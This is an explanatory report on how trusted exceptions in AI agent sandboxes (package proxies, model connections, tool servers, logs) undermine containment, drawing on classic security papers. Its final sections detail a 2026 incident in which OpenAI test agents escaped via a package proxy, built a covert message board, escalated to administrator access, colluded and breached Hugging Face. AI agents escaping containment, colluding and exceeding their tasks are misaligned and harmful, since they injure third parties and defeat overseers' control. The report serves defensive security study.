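# Trusted channels exempted from AI containment: how they fail and how they are audited

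## What an exempted trusted channel is

An exempted trusted channel is a component or connection that the designers of a containment scheme for AI agents trust and therefore do not restrict, inspect or question. A common example is the server from which an agent downloads software packages. Others are the connection between an agent and the language model that drives it, the helper programs that act on the agent's behalf, and the logs that record its actions. Companies run agents in sandboxes, which limit what the agents can read, change and contact. But an agent cut off from everything can do little work, so nearly every sandbox has such exceptions. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, each described a case in which files left a sandbox, or agents reached the internet, through an exempted channel.

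### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that can use tools to act, as well as answer questions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The LLM, or large language model, only produces text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command or write a file. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, adds the result to a running list of messages and sends the list back to the model, which writes its next step. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit.

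That surrounding software is called the harness. It passes the model its tasks, runs its tool calls and records the results. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, the harness must also determine how much of the computer the agent can access, and engineers use sandboxing to do this.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what the code inside it can reach or change. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Others are virtual machines, which have their own kernels and generally isolate code better. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, draws two boundaries around a sandbox: a south boundary that faces the host machine and protects its files and programs, and a north boundary that faces every other machine, including those on the internet. Network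 traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. It is usually controlled with an allowlist, which lists the permitted destinations so that all others can be blocked.

Containment of this kind differs from supervision. In *Agent approvals & security*, its documentation for the coding agent Codex, OpenAI distinguishes what the agent is technically able to do from when it must ask a person first. Supervision needs a monitor, which is a person, program or model that watches an agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or stop it. People do this badly when they get too many requests. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw. The company gives this as a reason to focus on hard limits.

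Many agents have no such limits. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents were running them in a sandbox. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the share among ordinary users may well be lower.

### Why an agent needs a way out: installing a package

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that turns spreadsheets into charts. The agent runs the program's tests, and they fail because a charting library is missing. The agent then runs the same one-line command a human programmer would use to install it. This starts a package manager, a standard tool for installing libraries, which contacts a public registry and downloads the library along with any other packages it needs. In a fully sealed sandbox, these requests fail. The harness returns an error message to the model, and the repair stops unless the agent finds another way to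 finish it.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the manual for running Claude Code on the company's servers, states that installs fail when network access is set to "None". The default is therefore "Trusted", which allows access to package registries, the code-hosting site GitHub and some cloud services. Other vendors make a similar compromise. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" baseline that allows access to package managers, code hosts and AI providers' interfaces. OpenAI offers Codex users a preset called "Common dependencies", and the list in its *Agent internet access* has about seventy domains, including google.com and microsoft.com.

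Stricter network rules can break ordinary coding work. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding tasks in a hardened environment and lists in a table many whose official solutions fail there, often because they fetch a compiler, a library or a model's weights from a host that isn't on the allowlist. The table also gives alternative solutions that stay within the rules, including at least one that needs no outbound network access, so some tasks can be done without the access their official solutions use. But someone had to find those alternatives, and an operator who wants routine work done will usually allow access to the package registry instead.

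Another remedy is to install everything beforehand. Codex runs a setup script with full internet access before handing control to the agent, which works offline by default. This suits open-ended tasks less well than projects whose needs someone can list in advance, because agent behavior is "generated, not known in advance" (*Sandlock*, 2026). The setup script itself also remains outside the restrictions.

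Sealing agents off works for fixed tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) ran its agents in a container with no route to the internet, no compiler and no Python. The researchers had chosen the ten tasks beforehand and could supply what each one needed. The agents still depended on a separate server that ran their attempts against the target software and returned the results. On nine of the ten tasks, this server was their only source of feedback.

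A package proxy is an internal server that fetches and stores packages for sandboxes, a middle option between giving them direct access to public registries and isolating them completely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network policy that can send registry requests to internal mirrors, partly to depend less on outside services. OpenAI had similar reasons for the proxy through which its agents later escaped in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A proxy removes the sandbox's direct connection to the internet but leaves it connected to a machine that is online. Security engineers call this a transitive path, meaning a route to a forbidden destination through one or more permitted services.

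Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents' access to a caching proxy in that incident was "entirely unnecessary". He may be right about a fixed set of test problems, and the sealed vulnerability tasks support his view. OpenAI says that one research environment served many workloads, only some of which needed packages or browsing.

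Exceptions also multiply once the first is in place. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair projects with vulnerable dependencies, left package registries open but blocked GitHub, where an agent might have found the published fix. Two projects could not be set up without GitHub, so the researchers exempted them from the block and relied instead on rules that covered only the agent's web-fetching tool.

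Even the strictest network settings leave open the agent's connection to its language model, because most agents reach the model over the network and cannot continue without it. SideKernel's network "kill switch" blocks all outside traffic except traffic to Anthropic's API. In Anthropic's own cloud sessions, the connection stays open even when network access is set to "None", and Anthropic warns that it may let data leave the virtual machine.

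### Four kinds of exemption

Containment schemes make exceptions in four ways, and a single component can enjoy several of them at once:

- A connection is allowed: a sandbox may contact a package registry and almost nothing else.
- Traffic is not inspected: a proxy checks the name of the site an agent contacts and never looks at what the agent sends there.
- A component has more authority than the agent: a helper program runs on the user's own machine, outside the sandbox, and acts on the agent's requests.
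- A component's output is accepted as true: a main agent believes a second agent's summary of a web page more readily than it would believe the page.

Allowed connections are the most familiar kind of trusted channel, and people can easily underestimate how much they permit. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to be able to contact the company's own interface. An outside researcher showed that files could be sent through that approved address to a stranger's account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function that anyone can reach through it.

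Inspecting traffic would narrow such a grant, but it requires extra setup. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code's local sandbox filters traffic by hostname without decrypting it, so the operator has to choose trustworthy domains. Beam's designers instead installed their own certificate authority in the sandboxes so that the network layer could decrypt connections, and then had to configure common package managers to accept that authority.

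Extra authority often comes with tool servers, which are programs outside the model that carry out actions for it, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's local MCP servers inside the virtual machine. It moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the machine was updated, and in some cases needed to connect to databases on the host. These reasons are sensible, but the virtual machine no longer confines the servers. Any such program can become a confused deputy, which is a program led to use its authority on behalf of a caller that has less. Some designs limit what the program can do for its caller. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's real GitHub credentials but accepts changes only to the branch the session is working on.

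Belief is the least visible kind, because no traffic rule covers it. A log or test result can mislead the people who rely on it without anything crossing a boundary. Anthropic raises the same worry about teams of agents, where a sub-agent's report may get undeserved trust because it came from "us". If the supervising software runs on the same machine as the agent, an agent that compromises the machine can also reach the audit records. *Airlock* (2026) proposes keeping these records in a separate protected virtual machine, so that they stay intact even after an agent has taken over both its sandbox and the operating system beneath it.

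### What "trusted" means

In computer security, a part of a system is called trusted if its failure can break the system's security, whether or not it has earned that trust. A part that will not fail is called trustworthy. A night guard with keys to every room is trusted in this sense even if the guard is a thief. Whether a part is trusted depends on the design of the system around it, not on how well anyone built or checked the part.

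Anthropic's wording shows how the two senses differ. Its default network level, "Trusted", allows access to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Yet Anthropic wrote in an engineering post that developers "already run npm install from untrusted sources several times a week." Both descriptions are fair, because the sandbox relies on what comes through the registry, and strangers write much of it.

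A system's trusted computing base consists of all the parts whose failure would break the system's security. For an agent, this includes the software that isolates the agent, and every exemption adds more parts, such as the proxy, the tool server or the program that writes the log. Pirch and colleagues write that sandboxing is effective only "if all relevant effects are mediated", and they name unsandboxed helper tools and unfiltered channels as ways to lose that protection. Outsiders can seldom check how large the base is. Willison (2026), praising Anthropic's post, complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

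### Three failures that are something else

Containment also fails in ways that involve no exemption, such as a flaw in a barrier or an opening someone forgot to close. The difference matters mostly for repair. Engineers can fix these failures without disrupting anyone's work, but an exemption exists because work depends on it, so removing it would disrupt that work.

A sandbox flaw is a fault in the software that isolates the agent, such as the kernel or the program that runs virtual machines. Anthropic reports that these parts have been dependable across its products and that its own allowlist proxy was what failed. That proxy was part of the isolation software, but the Cowork case counts as an exemption because the proxy applied its rule, which exempted the destination. Both kinds of failure can occur in one incident. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent gained full control of the virtual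 machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked it from the internet. It then got out through the package proxy. That proxy also had a software flaw, so a bug alone does not show which kind of failure occurred. The distinction depends on whether the agent had to break the isolation to reach the faulty program or the designers had put that program within its reach.

Some openings in containment are left by mistake rather than for a reason. If Claude Code's local sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A user who misses the warning has an unconfined agent that nobody decided to trust. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* reports a milder case. The researchers had withheld build tools so that agents would have to submit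 their attempts to the server, but the files for one task still contained a finished build of the target, and the agent ran it in 27 of 36 runs.

Finally, some operators grant internet access on purpose. Claude Code's cloud sessions have a "Full" access level, and Codex has an unrestricted option. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building software projects, agents are told that they have network access and are expected to install missing packages themselves. An agent that browses the web with this access may still do harm, but it has not escaped through an exception, because its network access was not restricted.

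## What computer security learned about trusted exceptions

Computer scientists were writing about trusted exceptions some fifty years before companies began running AI agents in sandboxes. By the early 1970s, many organisations had a single computer shared by users who had no reason to trust each other, and the US armed forces wanted to keep files with different levels of secrecy on the same machine. Terms such as "confinement" and "confused deputy" come from papers of that period and the following decade, which are about compilers, print queues and billing files.

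### Why confinement spreads

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service, which is a program that someone else wrote. The customer can stop the service from reading any other files, but the service might still pass the data to the service's owner. Wrong answers from the service would leave evidence, but the customer would probably never find out about a leak. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

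A service cannot leak data if it retains nothing between calls and never calls another program. Lampson named this rule "total isolation" and judged it "quite impractical", because a program can do almost nothing without calling the supervisor. The supervisor corresponds roughly to the core of a modern operating system.

Suppose a confined program, A, can call another program, B. If B is unconfined, A can give it the data and B can send the data anywhere, so confining A achieves nothing. If B is confined too, it can't send the data out itself, but it might call a third program, C, and the same argument applies to C. Lampson's transitivity rule therefore says that any program called by a confined program must also be confined, unless it is trusted. "Trusted" here means that the customer believes the program will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

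The supervisor has to be trusted, since nothing beneath it could confine it. The rule therefore concentrates trust in the programs where the chains of calls end. Those programs are not restricted, so the customer can only believe that they behave properly. A package proxy with its own internet connection is one such program, and the sandbox behind it is only as secure as the proxy.

It is hard to avoid helping a confined program leak data. Lampson listed every kind of leak he could think of and sorted them into three classes. Storage channels use anything the supervisor keeps that an outsider can later read, such as a file in the owner's directory. A file lock also works. If the supervisor stops two programs from using a file at once, each can detect whether the other has it open, and a series of these signals can spell out the data. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to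 receive, such as the bill for the service, whose amount can encode a few bits. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson thought that a careful supervisor could block all three. For the bill and the covert channels, he proposed "masking", in which the customer decides in advance what goes into them. A purchase order works the same way, since the customer states the price and the vendor may refuse the job. The supervisor would then have to hold the service to the agreed pattern of use, slowing it down if necessary. A customer who could accept some leakage might instead choose a limit on how much data a channel can carry, which is easier to enforce.

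Confinement depends on knowing every channel, and Lampson did not expect to find "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. He argues convincingly that confinement works if the supervisor is trustworthy, but he gives no test for whether a given supervisor is.

### Checking every access

Designers tried to make the supervisor easier to trust by putting its decisions about access in one place. The Anderson report, a 1972 US Air Force planning study, discussed a mechanism for this called a reference monitor. In a 1981 survey of security models, Landwehr describes it as standing between subjects, such as running programs, and objects, such as files, and rejecting any access the current rules don't allow. Every access must pass through the monitor, no other program may be able to tamper with it, and it must work correctly, which in practice means it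 should be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. The part of an operating system that implements the monitor is called the security kernel.

The first requirement is also one of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They called it complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so Codex's unrestricted setup script is a gap by this standard. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, and it casts doubt on any system that reuses the result of an earlier check to save time.

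Several other principles in the paper apply to exemptions. "Fail-safe defaults" favors allowlists, because a mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something that should work, and someone soon complains, while a mistake in a blocklist lets something through and may go unnoticed. "Least common mechanism" discourages parts that many users share, because each one could leak information between them and has to satisfy them all. The paper also casts doubt on relying on records of break-ins in place of prevention, since a clever attacker can erase the records.

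Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, finds that least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs, became a staple of security practice, while complete mediation "failed to thrive".

Complete mediation, even when designers follow it fully, guarantees only that the monitor checks each request against the rules. If the rules exempt a program by letting it do anything, the monitor will still check all of that program's requests, but it will grant every one.

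### Two rules, and the subjects excused from one

The best-known rules for such a monitor are those of David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the MITRE Corporation. Their first report was Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, and later volumes developed the model. Every object has a classification, such as secret, and every subject has a clearance. A subject also has a current level, which may be lower than its clearance but never higher. Leaving aside some detail about modes of access, the two rules are:

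- **Simple security property:** a subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification.
- ***-property** (pronounced "star-property"): a subject may write to an object only if the object's classification is at least as high as the subject's current level.

People often shorten these rules to "no read up" and "no write down". The first comes from the ordinary handling of paper documents. The second is needed because users run programs they did not write. A reliable officer's text editor could still contain a Trojan horse, hidden code that copies a secret report into an unclassified file.

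The full *-property also bars a subject from reading anything above its current level. If a subject s reads object a and writes object b, then L(a) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(b), where L(x) is the level of x. Information therefore moves only to the same level or a higher one. If another subject then reads b and writes c, we get L(a) ≤ L(b) ≤ L(c). As long as the levels stay fixed, the contents of a can never reach a file classified lower than a, however many programs copy them.

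But offices need to move some information to lower classification levels, as when they declassify old reports or remove sensitive passages so that more people can read the rest. Bell and LaPadula therefore applied the *-property to only some subjects and called the others trusted subjects. Landwehr explains that the model assumes trusted subjects will keep information safe even when their accesses break the rule.

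A trusted subject need not satisfy L(s) ≤ L(b), so if a program in the chain is trusted, the inequality no longer limits where the contents of a end up. The mathematics is still correct, but it covers only paths without a trusted subject. On other paths, security depends on how the trusted subject behaves, and Landwehr observed that the model "gives little guidance" on which processes should be trusted.

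Landwehr thought the model's main problem was that it forbids many operations that are in fact secure. Builders could obey it and deliver a badly limited system, or rely heavily on trusted processes to provide the functions people wanted.

### What a proof about the kernel leaves out

A security kernel was attractive because it promised to reduce the work of verification. If the kernel was proved secure, the rest of the software would no longer matter to security. Rushby (1981) argued in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that trusted processes destroy this advantage, using the example of a line-printer spooler, a program that holds documents until the printer is free and then deletes its copies.

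If a print spooler and all its files have the highest classification, users with lower clearances can't check on their own waiting jobs. So designers usually give each file its owner's level and run the spooler at the highest level, where it can read everything. The spooler can then print a confidential file but can't delete it afterwards, because deletion counts as writing and the *-property forbids writing to a lower level, so used files accumulate. The practical fix is to make the spooler a trusted process, exempt from the *-property. The kernel then no longer prevents the spooler, which can read everyone's secret documents, from writing to unclassified files.

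Guaranteeing security requires verifying the whole trusted computing base, here the kernel and every trusted process. In 1981 no formal model covered the combination, and Rushby complained that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove!"

In another of Rushby's examples, the exemption covered the system's main purpose. The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages going up went straight through, while those coming down needed a human officer's approval. Its builders used a kernel that allowed information to flow only upwards, so the downward transfers had to run in trusted processes that bypassed the kernel's restriction. Rushby doubted that the kernel had contributed much, and quoted Landwehr's remark that verifying these processes had taken "far more resources than originally planned".

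A proof about the kernel is still useful in such a system because it applies to every program that has no exemption, but it shows little about the programs most able to cause a leak. Moving the trusted functions into the kernel doesn't help much either. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, objects that a kernel that performs them all tends to become large, complex and unstructured.

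Rushby proposed designing a secure system as if each component had its own computer, connected to the others by a few known wires. Most components would then not need to be trusted, and each of the rest could have a specification suited to its task. A "separation kernel" would reproduce this arrangement on a single machine without enforcing any security policy of its own.

One of the paper's designs is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" component receives readable data and passes it to an encryption unit, and a "black" component sends the result to the network. The two components also have to exchange readable packet headers, so the design includes a bypass around the encryption. The red software is too large to verify, so Rushby puts a small "censor" on the bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers rather than user data. Some data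 might still get through, but Rushby expected a fairly simple censor to reduce the amount to an acceptable level.

The method also lets verifiers prove that the permitted channels are the only ones. They cut every permitted channel in a model of the system and show that the components are then completely isolated. This addresses Lampson's worry about undiscovered channels only for the kinds of channel the model can represent. Whether the censor works well must be verified separately.

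By the 1990s, official guidance included advice on exemptions. Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, states that exemptions "are not a license to violate policy". The guide warns that a security model that omits exempt programs may misdescribe the policy the system enforces, especially if those programs interact a lot with ordinary ones. Yet the government's criteria did not explicitly require anyone to model them. Designers often left out programs reserved for administrators because few people could use them, but Williams considers this a weak excuse, since such programs also offer more scope for abuse.

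The guide describes two ways to make exemptions narrower. The Army Secure Operating System named each exemption and tied it to one kind of rule. A process could use an exemption only if both the engineers who generated the system and the parent process had granted it. Other designs limited the exemption by giving a program two labels, one for the highest level it could read and one for the lowest level it could write. A spooler with the labels "secret" and "confidential" could still leak a secret document into a confidential file, but it couldn't write to an unclassified one.

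### The compiler and the billing file

A trusted program can also do damage when it isn't malicious and its code has no identifiable error. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translated users' code into machine instructions, in a directory named SYSX. If a user wanted debugging information, the compiler wrote it to whatever file the user named. It also wrote statistics about the use of the programming language to a fixed file in SYSX. So that it could write the statistics, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

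The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had applied its access rule correctly. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was right when its programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when the company added the license. The company had meant only to let the compiler write statistics, which was harmless, but the permission applied whenever the compiler opened a file.

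Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a flaw in each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users were entitled to write there. If it refused only the billing file, someone would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Meanwhile, the operating system's rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using. This would have prevented the accident, but some applications soon needed more than two.

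Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the company and the user. When it asked to open a file, it couldn't specify which authority it was using. His solution was to use capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. In a capability system, the company would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no ticket for it to pass on, and knowing the file's name wouldn't help.

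This removes the confusion because the same ticket identifies the file and carries the permission to write to it. Hardy, who worked for the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. He also warns that systems which merely added capabilities to the older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. A capability does not stop a caller from misusing access it does have, or an owner from giving the deputy a broader ticket than its job requires. Today's tool servers have the same problem.

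Under Lampson's definition, a trusted program must not help a confined one leak information. The Tymshare accident destroyed records and leaked nothing, but it suggests how hard that condition is to meet, because the compiler helped the user unintentionally.

### A compiler whose source looks clean

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in his Turing Award lecture that reading a program line by line is not enough to settle whether it deserves trust. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) dates the lecture to October 1983. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), appeared the following August.

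Programmers read a program's source code, but computers run the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing binary of the compiler has to translate each new version. Thompson described changing the compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and inserted a secret password while translating it. The login program's source would look normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source would notice the change.

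A second change removes that evidence. The altered compiler recognises its own source code and inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. Thompson needed to compile this version only once and install the binary as the official compiler. He could then delete both changes from the source. The official compiler would still turn the clean compiler source into another corrupted compiler, which would in turn produce a corrupted login program from clean source.

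Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. The same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, such as assemblers and loaders, and would be harder to detect closer to the hardware. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the Multics operating system.

The lecture extends the trusted computing base to the tools that built a program, the tools that built those tools, and the people who supplied them. Lampson's rule covers only the programs that a program calls while it runs, so it would not cover a compiler that built the program years earlier.

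Thompson's argument concerns only the reading of source code, so it does not rule out other kinds of checks. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his doctoral dissertation. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final binary with the suspect one. Under the right conditions the two should match exactly, and a difference is a reason to investigate. The tester still has to trust that the second compiler doesn't contain the same Trojan horse, but an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers.

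## A package proxy as the only way out: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they got out through Artifactory, a commercial package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own network so that agents could install software. OpenAI later published a long technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. No other failure of an exempted channel has such a full public record, although most of it comes from OpenAI itself.

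### One server, three exemptions

Each training or evaluation run had its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, and the rules differed by run. It intended some runs to have no internet access or tools, while others needed limited browsing or packages. Containers fetched packages from internal servers, including Artifactory. According to OpenAI, this reduced direct contact with the outside and made the system more reliable. Some runs could also use WebCache, a service that retrieved web content under central controls.

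OpenAI wanted to prevent unauthorised connections and visits to forbidden sites, and to track each model's network activity. In its first public statement, on July 21, the company called the environment for its hacking tests "highly isolated" because agents could use the network only to install packages through the proxy (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand.

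The proxy, however, had three exemptions:

- It could contact the internet, because downloading packages was its job. The rule that kept agents offline did not apply to it.
- Many runs logged in to it with the same credential, so its access rules treated a large number of separate agents as one user.
- Agents could write to it as well as read from it, and they could see what other agents had stored there.

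In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) likewise traces three separate isolation failures to this one service. Two agents could exchange messages through it without exploiting any flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity apart, so an agent installing packages could notice others doing the same. Lampson would have called the shared store a storage channel, and Saltzer and Schroeder had warned designers against components shared by many users.

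### From a missing file to administrator access

The earliest known misuse dates from April 20, when an agent wrote an arbitrary file to Artifactory. OpenAI's account of what agents were trying to do begins on May 8. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to Google Drive files that the agent could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material. Security engineers call this attack server-side request forgery, and it turns a server into a confused deputy. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server.

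Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in some other environment might have a copy, and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. Over time the notes became a message board, which the agents built with the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

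By May 26, agents could use request forgery to send requests through Artifactory to any address on the internet, partly because of what they had read on the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated run misused WebCache. They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, used them to write data to Hugging Face, and set up a small relay program there, which they used to run a Google search. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July intrusion. By the end of May, agents had used both official routes for outside material to do much more than install packages and read web pages.

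An internal team noticed some of this at the time, including message board activity and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The runs continued, and in June agents used Artifactory to contact an internal service as well as outside ones.

The next step came during an evaluation based on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and must write an attack that exploits the vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. To measure its models' maximum capability, OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work. On June 26, agents discovered a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They created administrator accounts and later installed plugins that let them run commands on the server.

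On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged port scanning in the research environment. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this alert and the May observation among the signals the company failed to act on. Willison (2026) is more forgiving and can see how a company might miss a tiny subset of its agents leaving each other messages in filenames on a package server. That defense is reasonable for April and early May, but not for June 27, when the responders had found the message board and understood what the agents were doing with it.

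### What the July rebuild fixed

The agents eventually produced so much traffic that Artifactory stopped working late on July 4, which forced a fuller investigation. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

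On July 6, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server and failed. But shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the server came back, agents loaded a public bug-tracking page. By that evening they also had a new message board.

| Exemption | What responders did on July 5–6 | What agents could do from July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the internet | Blocked vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the kinds of request agents could make | Send requests through the server by means of a different, previously unknown flaw |
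| Shared credential | Removed it from new runs | Create directories on the server without logging in |
| Common store | Erased the old messages, as a side effect of the rebuild | Leave messages in the names of directories |

The responders had improved security by closing the known route to administrator access. After the rebuild, agents' attempts to become administrators again failed until July 13, when they found another flaw. But agents could still contact Artifactory, which could still contact the internet. Agents also still shared the store after the shared credential was removed, because they could create directories with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages.

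OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not understand the significance of the message board. This may explain why they treated the episode as a break-in to clean up and did not ask whether thousands of supposedly separate agents should share a server.

The rebuild also could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July activity during the weeks when agents had a message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI found that in one of the model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often as training went on. Some earned rewards when the probing helped them finish a task. Erasing the messages therefore did not remove the agents' tendency to look for such a channel.

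### The intrusion and its discovery

On July 9, an agent with full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox got past OpenAI's outbound controls by going through Artifactory, the package proxy. Agents also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. This gave them a more flexible connection than the proxy did.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on July 11, agents used a file-disclosure flaw at Hugging Face to obtain credentials for its production systems. That afternoon, they used a code-injection flaw to run their first command on one of its machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By July 13, they had run code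 on 41 production workers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. It announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 records. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

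Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where on July 19 they gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts that day, and staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, the proxy that had let the agents out, which helped identify where they came from.

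Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations.

On July 19, after the Hugging Face attack was over, agents running on a different internal model found material for forging administrator credentials in a part of Artifactory's shared cache that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there, and the new ones used it to regain administrator access. Horatau says the clean-up after the first compromise missed this material. But in OpenAI's timeline, the server's signing key was stolen on July 13, a week after the rebuild, which suggests a different explanation. If that date is right, no clean-up took place between the run that left the material and the run that used it.

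### How many agents took part, and what they wanted

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks from July 7. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

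Only a small minority of the agents therefore used the board. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent with a large remaining budget began assigning work to others, and for a time it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

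Some agents refused to take part, including one quoted by OpenAI that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One held back until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Messages on the board had no official standing, so this agent was trusting the board without question, much as OpenAI had trusted the proxy.

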